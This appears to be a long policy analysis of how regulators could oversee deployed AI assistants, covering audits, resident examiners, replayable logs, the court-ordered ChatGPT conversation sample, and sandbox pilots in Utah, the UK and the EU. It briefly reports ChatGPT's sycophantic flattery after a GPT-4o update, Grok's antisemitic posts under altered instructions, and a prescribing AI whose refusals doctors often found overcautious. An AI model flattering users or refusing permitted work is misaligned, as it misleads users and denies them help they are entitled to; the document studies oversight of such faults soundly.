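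With white-box access to a model's weights, an auditor can explore situations that haven't occurred yet. For example, the auditor could search for sentences that, if they appeared on a web page, would lead the model to recommend a dangerous diet. But the weights can't show whether any real page contains such a sentence, or how often ChatGPT's search function would pick that page, so the auditor could learn that the failure is possible but not how often users experience it.

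The EU's access to the "system state" could allow a test that neither method provides alone. The Commission could take 200 real conversations in which an assistant gave diet advice, along with the saved web pages, memories and system prompt, and rerun each one with one part removed. If 60 of the original answers were risky but only 20 were risky after the memories were removed, the memories would be a likely cause. Repeating each run several times would show how much of the difference was due to chance. xAI used the same approach to find the three lines it blamed for Grok's behaviour. The provider would need to have saved everything that went into each answer, and the Commission would need a lawful way to use private conversations.

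### What bank examiners can and cannot see

An evaluation describes a system at one point in time, and the provider can change it the next day. Regulators could instead keep people inside the company, as some US bank regulators do. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has long stationed teams of examiners full-time at the largest ones. The examiners read internal reports, question managers and follow decisions as the bank makes them.

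A resident examiner at OpenAI in April 2025 might have heard the staff's concerns about sycophancy before the public noticed the problem, and could have asked why no release test covered it. An examiner at xAI in July would have had much less time, but could have copied Grok's full instructions the next morning, which outsiders have never been able to do.

Placing examiners inside a company does not guarantee that they will act on what they learn. Wells Fargo employees opened accounts without customers' permission for years before the practice became a national scandal in 2016. In its *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), the OCC found that its staff had known by early 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints related to sales incentives, information that no outside tester could have obtained. The examiners raised the complaints with a senior manager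 but did not make the bank investigate the cause, and the practice continued for years.

An audit firm could also keep a lasting presence in a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, audits are of limited length and auditors have some access to private information, which is roughly the best current practice. Auditors at higher levels see more of the company and its records. At the fourth level, checks are continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

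Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for all leading AI developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The highest levels will need further research and new technical tools. For an assistant that changes every week, a continuous audit is attractive mainly because it could follow each change to the prompt.

### Amodei's call and Anthropic's draft bill

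In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside AI companies. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a US law that would also require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal mainly concerns dangerous abilities in new models, but an evaluator inside the company could also examine changes to prompts and filters if the law allowed it.

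A month earlier, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

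The court test would be very hard to meet. ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's antisemitic posts were serious, but a government lawyer would have struggled to call either an imminent catastrophe. The EU's interim measures require urgency and a risk of serious damage, so they can apply to smaller dangers. The Commission can impose them without first going to court, which gives a provider less protection against a mistaken decision.

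Experienced evaluators are scarce, and not requiring licences would let small research groups do the work. But a company might then pick an evaluator who depends on it for income. The EU's rules for experts offer a compromise. They don't require a licence, but the Commission must check each expert's ties to AI companies.

### Capture, secrecy and cost

Examiners who spend years inside a company may start to see things as its managers do, a problem known as capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its bank supervision. His 2009 report found that examiners were too deferential to the banks, and one employee told him that capture had set in within weeks. Bank regulators try to limit capture by rotating their lead examiners, and under US law senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.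 A drawback of rotation in AI is that a new examiner would need time to learn how a company's prompts, filters and routes fit together.

Critics also use "capture" for companies that shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies can afford resident evaluators more easily than small rivals, so requiring every company to have them could protect the leaders from competition. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by applying the rule only to companies with the most powerful models or the most users.

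Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. US bank examiners' reports are confidential, so depositors can't tell whether an examiner found nothing or found a problem and let it pass. AI companies have good reasons to keep their filters and prompts private, but an evaluator could publish the date, the system version, the questions examined and the conclusion without revealing them.

Resident evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had broken rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, linked the dismissal to how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI says the firings "were not about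 safety concerns or speaking out".

A law could say in advance what staff may tell an evaluator, so that neither has to guess. Employees could also report directly to the AI Office, which, Mätzler notes, has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

US banks pay for much of their own supervision through fees to the OCC. In the EU, the AI Office can recover its full costs from a company when it finds a violation, but this would not pay for examiners who spend a year at a company and find nothing wrong.

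Finding enough qualified people may be harder than finding the money. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Stationing four people at each of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied would take all 36, leaving nobody to run an Article 92 evaluation. The recitals to the Digital Omnibus call for more permanent technical staff but leave the amount to the EU's budget process.

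With so few people, the AI Office would have to choose where to send them. Cheap automated monitoring of APIs could help it choose, but would miss many changes that affect only the chat app. If companies had to report every change to a prompt or filter, the office would learn of some of those changes. One examiner could then visit several companies and compare each company's reports with its server records.

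## Logging duties and the 20 million ChatGPT conversations

An examiner can compare a company's reports with its server records only if the company has kept those records. They need to include more than the saved chat, which shows what the user and the assistant wrote but not the hidden parts that shaped the answer.

### What a replayable record contains

A record is replayable if an outsider can feed its contents back into the same model and see whether the same fault appears. For an assistant with memory and web search, the record must contain nine items.

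| Item | A question it could settle |
|---|---|
| User's input | Did the user mention an illness? |
| User context | Which memories and age estimate did ChatGPT have? |
| Retrieved text | Did the web page name the wrong candidate, or did Bing Chat misread it? |
| System prompt | Which instructions was Grok following on 8 July 2025? |
| Model snapshot | Did the answer come from GPT-5.2 Instant before or after its February update? |
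| Settings | How randomly did the model pick words, and which filters were on? |
| Tool calls | What did the assistant search for or calculate, and what came back? |
| Output | What exactly did the user read? |
| Time | Did the answer come before or after a fix? |

A replay will rarely match the original word for word, so the auditor would run it perhaps 20 times and count how often the fault recurs. The provider also has to keep the old model, because even a perfect record of an answer from the retired Claude 3 Haiku is of limited use unless Anthropic can still run that version.

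A replay can't show who approved a change or why. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording those decisions in the same log as the technical changes. Each approval entry would list the person responsible, the reason, the systems covered and any conditions, such as a limit to one country.

### A bank's mortgage assistant

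In one scenario, a bank adapts a commercial model to answer customers' questions about mortgages. Months later, a loan officer passes on a complaint from a customer who followed the assistant's advice. The bank's underwriters had then said the recommended mortgage didn't suit the customer's income and risk profile.

At many companies, the facts needed to investigate are scattered across emails, settings files and several software tools. With an audit trail, the bank's investigators would search for events around the date of the conversation and find which version was live, the test results behind its release, which customers could use it, and the prompt template and search settings at the time. They would also see who approved the launch and whether anyone had waived a standard check.

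They still might not find the conversation. To protect privacy, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the trail can hold only hashes and shortened, redacted messages, with links to fuller logs under stricter access. If the bank has deleted the fuller log but the customer saved the chat, the hash can show that the customer's copy is genuine. If nobody has the text, the bank knows which system gave the advice but not what the advice was.

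The trail uses a hash chain to expose tampering. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If somebody at the bank later changes "prompt 7" to "prompt 8" in an old entry, that entry's hash no longer matches, and neither do the links after it. But a bank that controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so an outsider should regularly receive a copy of the latest one. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using an external timestamping service for this.

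A hash chain also can't reveal that the software failed to create an entry. During Grok's July 2025 incident, a log that recorded only the prompt file staff meant to use would have shown the wrong prompt, even if every hash was valid. The log has to record the text that reaches the model.

### The cost of storage

The following figures are invented. Suppose an assistant has a billion conversations a day, each with 20 kB of text, for a total of 20 terabytes (TB) a day. If the assistant also reads ten web pages of 50 kB in each conversation, saving the pages adds 500 TB a day. Keeping everything for six months would take about 95,000 TB. At $20 per terabyte a month, that would cost $1.9 million a month. A large provider could afford this, but storage might be a noticeable expense for a small provider whose assistant retrieves a similar amount per conversation.

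The provider could save space by storing each version of a popular page once. System prompts take almost no space because millions of conversations share the same prompt and each record needs only a reference to it.

Saving a 32-byte hash of each page instead would take less storage, adding just 0.32 TB a day. But a hash can only confirm text that survives elsewhere. If a newspaper has since corrected its article, an auditor can use the hash to tell that the page has changed, but can't recover the original text from it.

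### The AI Act's logging rules

The AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) to monitor it. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6), as quoted by the software company Flux Point Studios, sets the same minimum for deployers. In the bank scenario, the logs could therefore have been deleted before a complaint arrived after seven months.

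Under Article 21, a regulator can demand a provider's logs if it gives reasons. The Act creates no similar right for researchers. Users can request their own personal data under EU data protection law, but the data they receive wouldn't necessarily include the system prompt.

These duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The EU postponed them partly because technical standards were missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

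Most general assistants will fall outside the logging duty even then. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for almost anything, and answering questions isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A bank's assistant that only explains mortgages would probably fall outside the duty too, while one that assesses customers' creditworthiness would be high-risk. The definition of a deployer also excludes people using AI in their private lives.

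An employer that uses ChatGPT to rank job applicants could itself become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to keep the logs it controls, but OpenAI would still hold the hidden prompt and the routing records.

For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't specify which data to record. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises companies to decide this based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. The Act gives a detailed list only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

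A logging standard could provide a similar list for assistants. Without a standard, one provider might think it enough to record that a model answered at 14:05, while another might save all nine items. A standard could also set a common format, so a regulator could follow one answer through several companies' records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a shared core with extra rules for riskier uses, such as requiring the log to contain an approval before a system can go live.

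### The order to keep deleted chats

A copyright lawsuit, not a logging law, gave outsiders access to ChatGPT conversations on a large scale. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers joined in. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. Users' conversations could show how often ChatGPT does this.

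In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its conversation logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI objected that privacy laws around the world give people the right to have such data deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would keep these chats without a court order, and the publishers had argued that there were a significant number of them.

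Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user or a privacy law required deletion. The European Commission's later order to keep Grok's records also preserved evidence, but keeping X's own documents raises fewer privacy problems than keeping the chats of people who have nothing to do with a lawsuit.

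OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld the order in June, according to Law360. The duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months, though OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already saved.

In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI took no steps to comply and kept deleting conversations. OpenAI had told users in June 2025 that it was storing the data in a separate, secure system. Outsiders can't tell who is right because much of the testimony in the published motion is redacted.

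### How 20 million conversations reached the publishers

OpenAI compresses old conversations and moves them into long-term storage, where it can search them by details such as the date but has to decompress a conversation to search its text. OpenAI and the publishers therefore agreed to use a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The sample covers consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024.

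OpenAI and the publishers then disagreed about how much of the sample the publishers could see. OpenAI wanted to search it for the publishers' content and hand over only the matches. The publishers wanted all of it, and on 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to provide the whole sample with identifying details removed.

OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The publishers themselves had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI compared the order to a case in which an appeals court stopped regulators from getting thousands of wiretapped calls before the irrelevant ones had been excluded.

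Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the material, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). He considered the privacy interest weaker than in the wiretap case because users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judges also rejected OpenAI's proposal to search first.

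A regulator would have another reason to want the whole sample, because a keyword search can find passages from a newspaper but could miss dangerous advice about fasting if it contains no unusual words. If the provider ran the search, it would also influence which faults the regulator could find.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say that OpenAI had removed personal details from 78 million of these conversations by June 2023 but told the court that doing the same for 20 million would be slow and expensive. OpenAI replied in May 2026 that the 78 million had been, since April 2025, on a computer the publishers could inspect.

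The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations and to accept that the full logs would have shown extensive use of their articles. OpenAI did not immediately comment, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In early November, both sides were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright questions without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

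### What the sample could tell a regulator

A sample this large would help a regulator find rare faults. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a test of 1,000 questions would probably find none, but a random sample of 20 million conversations would contain about 2,000 dangerous answers.

Finding them is harder. At a minute per conversation, one full-time reader would need almost 200 years, so a regulator would have to use an AI judge. If the judge caught all 2,000 dangerous conversations but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would add about 20,000 false alarms, and its raw count would be eleven times the true number. People could read all 22,000 flagged conversations in under 400 hours, which is manageable.

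The sample is also incomplete. The publishers say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations they had selected, partly because it had deleted them and partly because of processing errors. If people tend to delete their most sensitive chats, the sample could understate how common dangerous conversations are. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of conversations were deleted, and 0.1% of those were dangerous compared with 0.01% of the rest, the true rate would be 0.0145%, which is 45% higher than the rate in the sample.

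According to the publishers, the replacements also left the sample with too few conversations that used web search. The sample ends in November 2024, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT search only that October, so it probably had few such conversations to begin with. It also contains no conversations with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Even a complete set of chats would lack much of the information needed to replay them. The publishers' lawyers asked OpenAI what the fields in its logs meant, and OpenAI answered in March 2025 that it had no documentation covering all of them. A regulator that received such logs might find a code for a filter or a model version and not know what it meant. A logging standard could prevent this with little extra work by requiring a description of each field.

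### How well de-identification works

Software can delete names, phone numbers and email addresses from a chat, but the rest of the text may still identify someone, such as a user who describes being the only vet in a small town and going through a divorce. OpenAI's objection cites a case from 2006, when AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches.

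AOL's data was riskier in two ways. AOL published it for anyone to use, whereas a court order restricts who can see the ChatGPT sample and what they can do with it. AOL also grouped each person's searches under a number, so readers could combine many small clues. The ChatGPT sample contains few, if any, conversations from most users, because the publishers put the number of stored conversations in the tens of billions, and 20 million is at most about one in a thousand of those. In a random draw of that size, a user with 162 conversations, the average among the people who donated their histories to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, would have about a 15% chance of appearing in the sample and only a 1% chance of appearing more than once.

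This protects users, but it also removes the history an auditor would need to rate answers with knowledge of each person's earlier conversations, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did.

Stricter redaction can also cause problems by removing useful information. OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable" in January, according to the publishers' motion, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions a week later. The publishers complain that this version still hides some of their names and web addresses. For a health regulator, an overcautious tool might black out the ages and illnesses that make some advice dangerous.

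Nobody has published a test of how many people in the sample an expert could identify. A regulator could commission one before receiving any data by giving a small team a few hundred de-identified chats from volunteers and asking it to find out who wrote them.

A regulator could also leave the data with the provider and inspect it there. The publishers did this with OpenAI's training data, in a locked-down setup in San Francisco. They counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. A regulator would do better to run the inspection computers itself.

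### Summaries instead of conversations

A provider can also analyse the conversations itself and share only the totals. Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool for this, in December 2024. A Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and writes a short description without personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio then drops groups that contain too few people or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information. Staff might learn what share of users want help building websites, without reading anyone's chat.

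In Anthropic's own test on about 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. That is accurate enough to show what people use an assistant for, but it is weaker evidence of whether Clio could count harmful answers, which are rarer and harder to recognise than topics.

Dropping small groups protects privacy but can hide the cases a regulator most wants to find. Suppose a provider summarises a million conversations and drops any group smaller than 200. If one conversation in 10,000 encourages an eating disorder, those 100 conversations either disappear from the summary or merge into a larger group such as "diet and fitness".

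The regulator also has to trust the provider's choice of conversations, its instructions to the model and its selection of totals to share. A provider could produce a reassuring summary by leaving out long conversations, and the regulator could not tell from the summary alone.

Letting the regulator read a few of the original conversations would help. The provider would first give the regulator one hash covering the whole sample, so it couldn't swap conversations later. The regulator would then choose 300 at random from those the provider had classified as harmless. If it found no dangerous answers among them, it could be 95% confident that the provider had misclassified no more than about 1% of that group. This would catch a careless or dishonest summary but not a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000.

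Users may object even to that much reading. In Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users accuse OpenAI of letting outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. A regulator's staff could read fewer private chats by using summaries to decide where to look and taking more of the 300 conversations from groups such as health advice for teenagers. The regulator would then have to adjust its error estimate, because the sample would overrepresent those groups.

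## Sandboxes, supervised pilots and changes approved in advance

Stored conversations let a regulator study an assistant's faults after users have encountered them. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product in limited use, often with some rules relaxed, while the regulator watches. The company wants permission to operate, so the regulator can demand information in return.

### Utah's legal waiver

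Utah has used its sandbox to let AI systems prescribe medicine, which state law normally allows only licensed professionals to do. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, signs an agreement with a company, and the agency that enforces the relevant rule must sign too. For medicine, this is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, which promises not to enforce certain licensing rules as long as the company follows an agreed plan.

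Each waiver covers one company, one product and one set of tasks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a waiver lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice and end it at any time for any reason. Patients keep the right to sue for malpractice, and a licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription.

The first prescribing pilot began with Doctronic, a company that signed its agreement in October 2025. Its AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI checks the prescription against a database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then renews the prescription or passes the case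 to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

In October 2026, Utah approved three more health AI pilots that could eventually provide care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One lets the company Nolla Health diagnose acne and write new prescriptions.

### Nolla Health's three stages

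Nolla's AI can prescribe only a short list of creams and gels. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review the AI's decisions after it makes them, and from then on they check a weekly sample, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

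The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the stages a little differently. In the first stage, two doctors must approve each prescription, and the last stage includes a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and must never have missed a hard stop, such as the rule against treating pregnant patients.

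In the first stage, the doctors can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the pharmacy, but from the second stage on they can only discover it afterwards. Reviewing every prescription is expensive for a service that starts at $4.99 a month, so the company has a reason to leave the first stage quickly.

The early stages provide less evidence than they might seem to. If the doctors find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. After 500 patients with no serious errors, that limit falls to 0.6%.

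Sampling is slower still. In this invented example, doctors check 50 randomly chosen cases a week.

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in a week | Expected errors in ten weeks | Chance of ten or more errors in ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 5 | 3% |
| 3% | 78% | 15 | 93% |

A week with one error is common at both rates, so it is weak evidence for either. Ten weeks of samples separate the two much better, but only if the system stays the same. If an update tripled the error rate from 1% to 3% after five weeks, the samples would contain ten errors on average, and an alarm set at ten would go off only about half the time. It would be better to start a new count after each update, but the doctors can do that only if they know when updates happen.

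### Does a model update restart the stages?

If Nolla replaced its model after the 450th patient and the count continued, the pilot would reach 500 after only 50 patients had used the new model. Even if the new model made no errors with those 50, its true error rate could be as high as 6%.

Doctronic expects to change its system during the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company to use clinical outcomes in further training and regularly update its safety settings. It doesn't require the pilot to return to an earlier phase after such an update. Doctronic needs written approval to amend its plan, for example to add a drug, but it could reasonably argue that the plan already allows a retrained model.

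In Utah, a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event returns a pilot to full review by doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* also asks applicants how they would return to the previous phase if their results got worse. But these triggers respond to signs of trouble, and a model update can create a risk before those signs appear.

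In the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah, its AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%, and the doctors considered about a third of those refusals too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

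That would be a sensible improvement, but the 91% applies to the system before the tuning. The extra approvals would come from cases the old version had rated doubtful, so they may well be harder than the ones the doctors had already checked.

Utah has already accepted a similar argument about drugs. Doctronic was originally due to leave the first phase after 250 patients in total. Now each group of medicines must reach 250 prescriptions, because good results with blood pressure pills are weak evidence about antidepressants. The state could treat model versions the same way and require, say, 100 fully reviewed cases after each significant update. Doctronic already has to log every decision its AI makes, so adding a version number to each entry should take little work.

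### What Utah's reviewers can see

Utah gets much more information than an outside tester does. Before signing an agreement, its staff can try to make a demonstration version fail. Afterwards they receive monthly reports, and outside auditors can examine decision logs with the patients' identities removed. The cases involve real patients, whose medical histories are very hard to reproduce with test accounts.

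The reviewers still depend on the AI for some of their information. Doctronic's doctors used what the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, the doctor might wrongly approve the renewal too, and the case would count as agreement.

Agreement rates also need to be compared with how often doctors agree with each other. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions in another Utah pilot, must reach more than 98% agreement in its first 250 cases and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% would not meet that standard, but its own pilot agreement sets no minimum rate.

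Even a strict threshold can let a weaker system through. If doctors would disagree with an AI in 3% of all cases, it would still have about a one in eight chance of passing Legion's first test.

Utah's medical licensing board objected to the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned about only after the system was live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good reason in the first phase, but it won't apply once the AI sends renewals directly to pharmacies. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

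After about three months, Utah reported no serious safety incidents. An outside team had found potential vulnerabilities when it tried to misuse the system, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

The public can read the agreements and drug lists. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies are also expected to publish quarterly updates on the pilot's current phase and how often doctors disagreed with the AI. The items expected in these updates don't include model versions, so a reader couldn't tell whether a drop in disagreement came from a better model or easier cases.

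### Two British trials

Two UK regulators run supervised trials without waiving their ordinary rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and insurers, started AI Live Testing in 2025 for firms ready to use AI with customers. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, started the AI Airlock in 2024 for medical products that existing rules don't fit well.

| | AI Live Testing | AI Airlock |
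|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Financial firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander in the first group | Makers of medical AI, with five products in the first round and seven in the second |
| What the regulator saw | The firm's whole system, its tests, its risk controls and the role of human staff | Test results and evidence on problems such as invented facts, much of it from workshops and simulations |
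| What it published | Participants' names and its approach to testing | Products' names and lessons from the pilot |

The FCA's approach suits assistants better in one respect, because it examines the whole system a firm is preparing to deploy. A bank's chatbot that answers well in a laboratory might answer badly once it has access to a customer's debt records. The FCA also brought in Advai, a specialist testing company, so it didn't have to rely only on its own staff.

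The Airlock can study a problem in more depth before patients are at risk. One product in its first round drafted the summary at the end of a radiology report, and another answered doctors' questions using official medical guidelines. Simulations make it easier to compare versions of a system because each can be given the same scan or question, but they can't show what busy doctors will do with the answers.

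Both regulators share general lessons with the industry. A bank customer or patient needs error rates for a named version to know how often a particular assistant makes mistakes, and a list of participants doesn't provide them.

### The EU's sandboxes

Articles 57 to 61 of the AI Act require every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed it to 2 August 2027. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems for its trial in April 2025. It later published guides to help other companies comply with the Act.

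A company and a regulator agree on a plan for developing and testing a system, usually before it goes on sale. If the company follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, the regulator won't fine it for breaking the Act. The company remains liable for any harm it causes. At the end, the regulator writes a report on the results, but the public can read it only if the company and the regulator both agree.

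Article 59 could help with user context. It lets companies in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose to develop certain systems in the public interest, such as public health systems. They must keep the data in a protected environment and delete it afterwards. Under these limits, a regulator might be able to watch a health assistant work with real medical histories.

Under Article 60, companies can also test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months. Article 61 protects participants by requiring their informed consent, but people who agree to a trial may differ from those who use an assistant during a crisis.

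### Changes approved in advance

Sandboxes cover a new product's first months, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a method for later updates. A maker of medical software normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the product's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some of these changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

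According to the FDA's guidance on AI software from December 2024, the plan has three parts:

- A description of the changes the company wants to make, specific enough for the FDA to assess.
- A protocol for making them, including the data for retraining, the tests, the scores the new version must reach and the steps for releasing it.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

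The FDA gives the example of intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The company that makes it could plan to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, provided that it detects at least as many unstable patients as before. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without another application. But the company would have to apply again before claiming that the software predicts instability 15 minutes in advance.

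A plan like this could have helped before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because it would have required OpenAI to assess its changes together as well as one by one. It would still have missed the sycophancy unless the protocol included a test for it.

Few of the more than 1,000 AI devices on the FDA's list have a change control plan. The method works best when a product has a narrow task and its errors are easy to count. The alarm software, for example, either detects an unstable patient or misses one. A generative model can write almost anything, so an update that improves its answers about acne could also make it worse at recognising an emergency. The company would have to think to test for that.

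A company that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model can promise the FDA to test every update, but the provider may change the model without notice. Using a dated snapshot of the model would help until the provider retires it. The company could also monitor the API cheaply for changes and, if it detects one, stop the chatbot until it has repeated its tests.

### The EU's test for a substantial modification

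The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. After a "substantial modification", a provider must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented from the start don't count as substantial.

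For example, a company might assess software that ranks job applicants and document a plan to retrain it every month within fixed accuracy limits. An update within those limits wouldn't require a new assessment. If the company began using the software to decide which employees to dismiss, it would have to assess the software again because the purpose would have changed.

The main difference from the American system is that the FDA reviews the plan before the company can use it, while under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own products. A regulator may therefore not see the list of planned changes until it asks. A provider could list "regular improvements to the model" and later argue that this covered almost anything. Abraham and Bucknall's proposed triggers would be harder to interpret so broadly because they depend partly on measured changes in behaviour.

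Most general assistants aren't high-risk under the Act, so this test wouldn't have applied to the GPT-4o update or to Grok's new instructions.

### Would this work for ChatGPT?

Critics can fairly object that sandboxes attract only a few willing companies. Doctronic approached Utah with a proposal, and a company with a worse product could have stayed away. X left Grok out of three annual risk reports that EU law required, so a regulator could hardly have counted on X to volunteer Grok for a trial.

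Utah replies that its pilots are meant to produce evidence about whether a rule should change. Willing companies can provide some of that evidence by showing that careful AI prescribing is possible. But if Utah made AI prescribing legal for everyone, less careful companies would enter the market too. Unless the new law kept the staged reviews, the pilot's results would be a poor guide to what patients could expect.

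An assistant's size is a weaker objection than it seems, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many conversations it contains. Nobody could review 10% of the conversations of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, but a regulator would need about the same number of conversations whether an assistant had a million users or a billion.

The lack of a fixed purpose is a more serious problem. Two doctors can usually agree whether to renew a blood pressure prescription, and the AI can wait for their approval. ChatGPT's users ask about tax, grief and homework and expect an answer within seconds. Nobody can approve each reply in advance, and for many questions reviewers would disagree about what makes a good answer.

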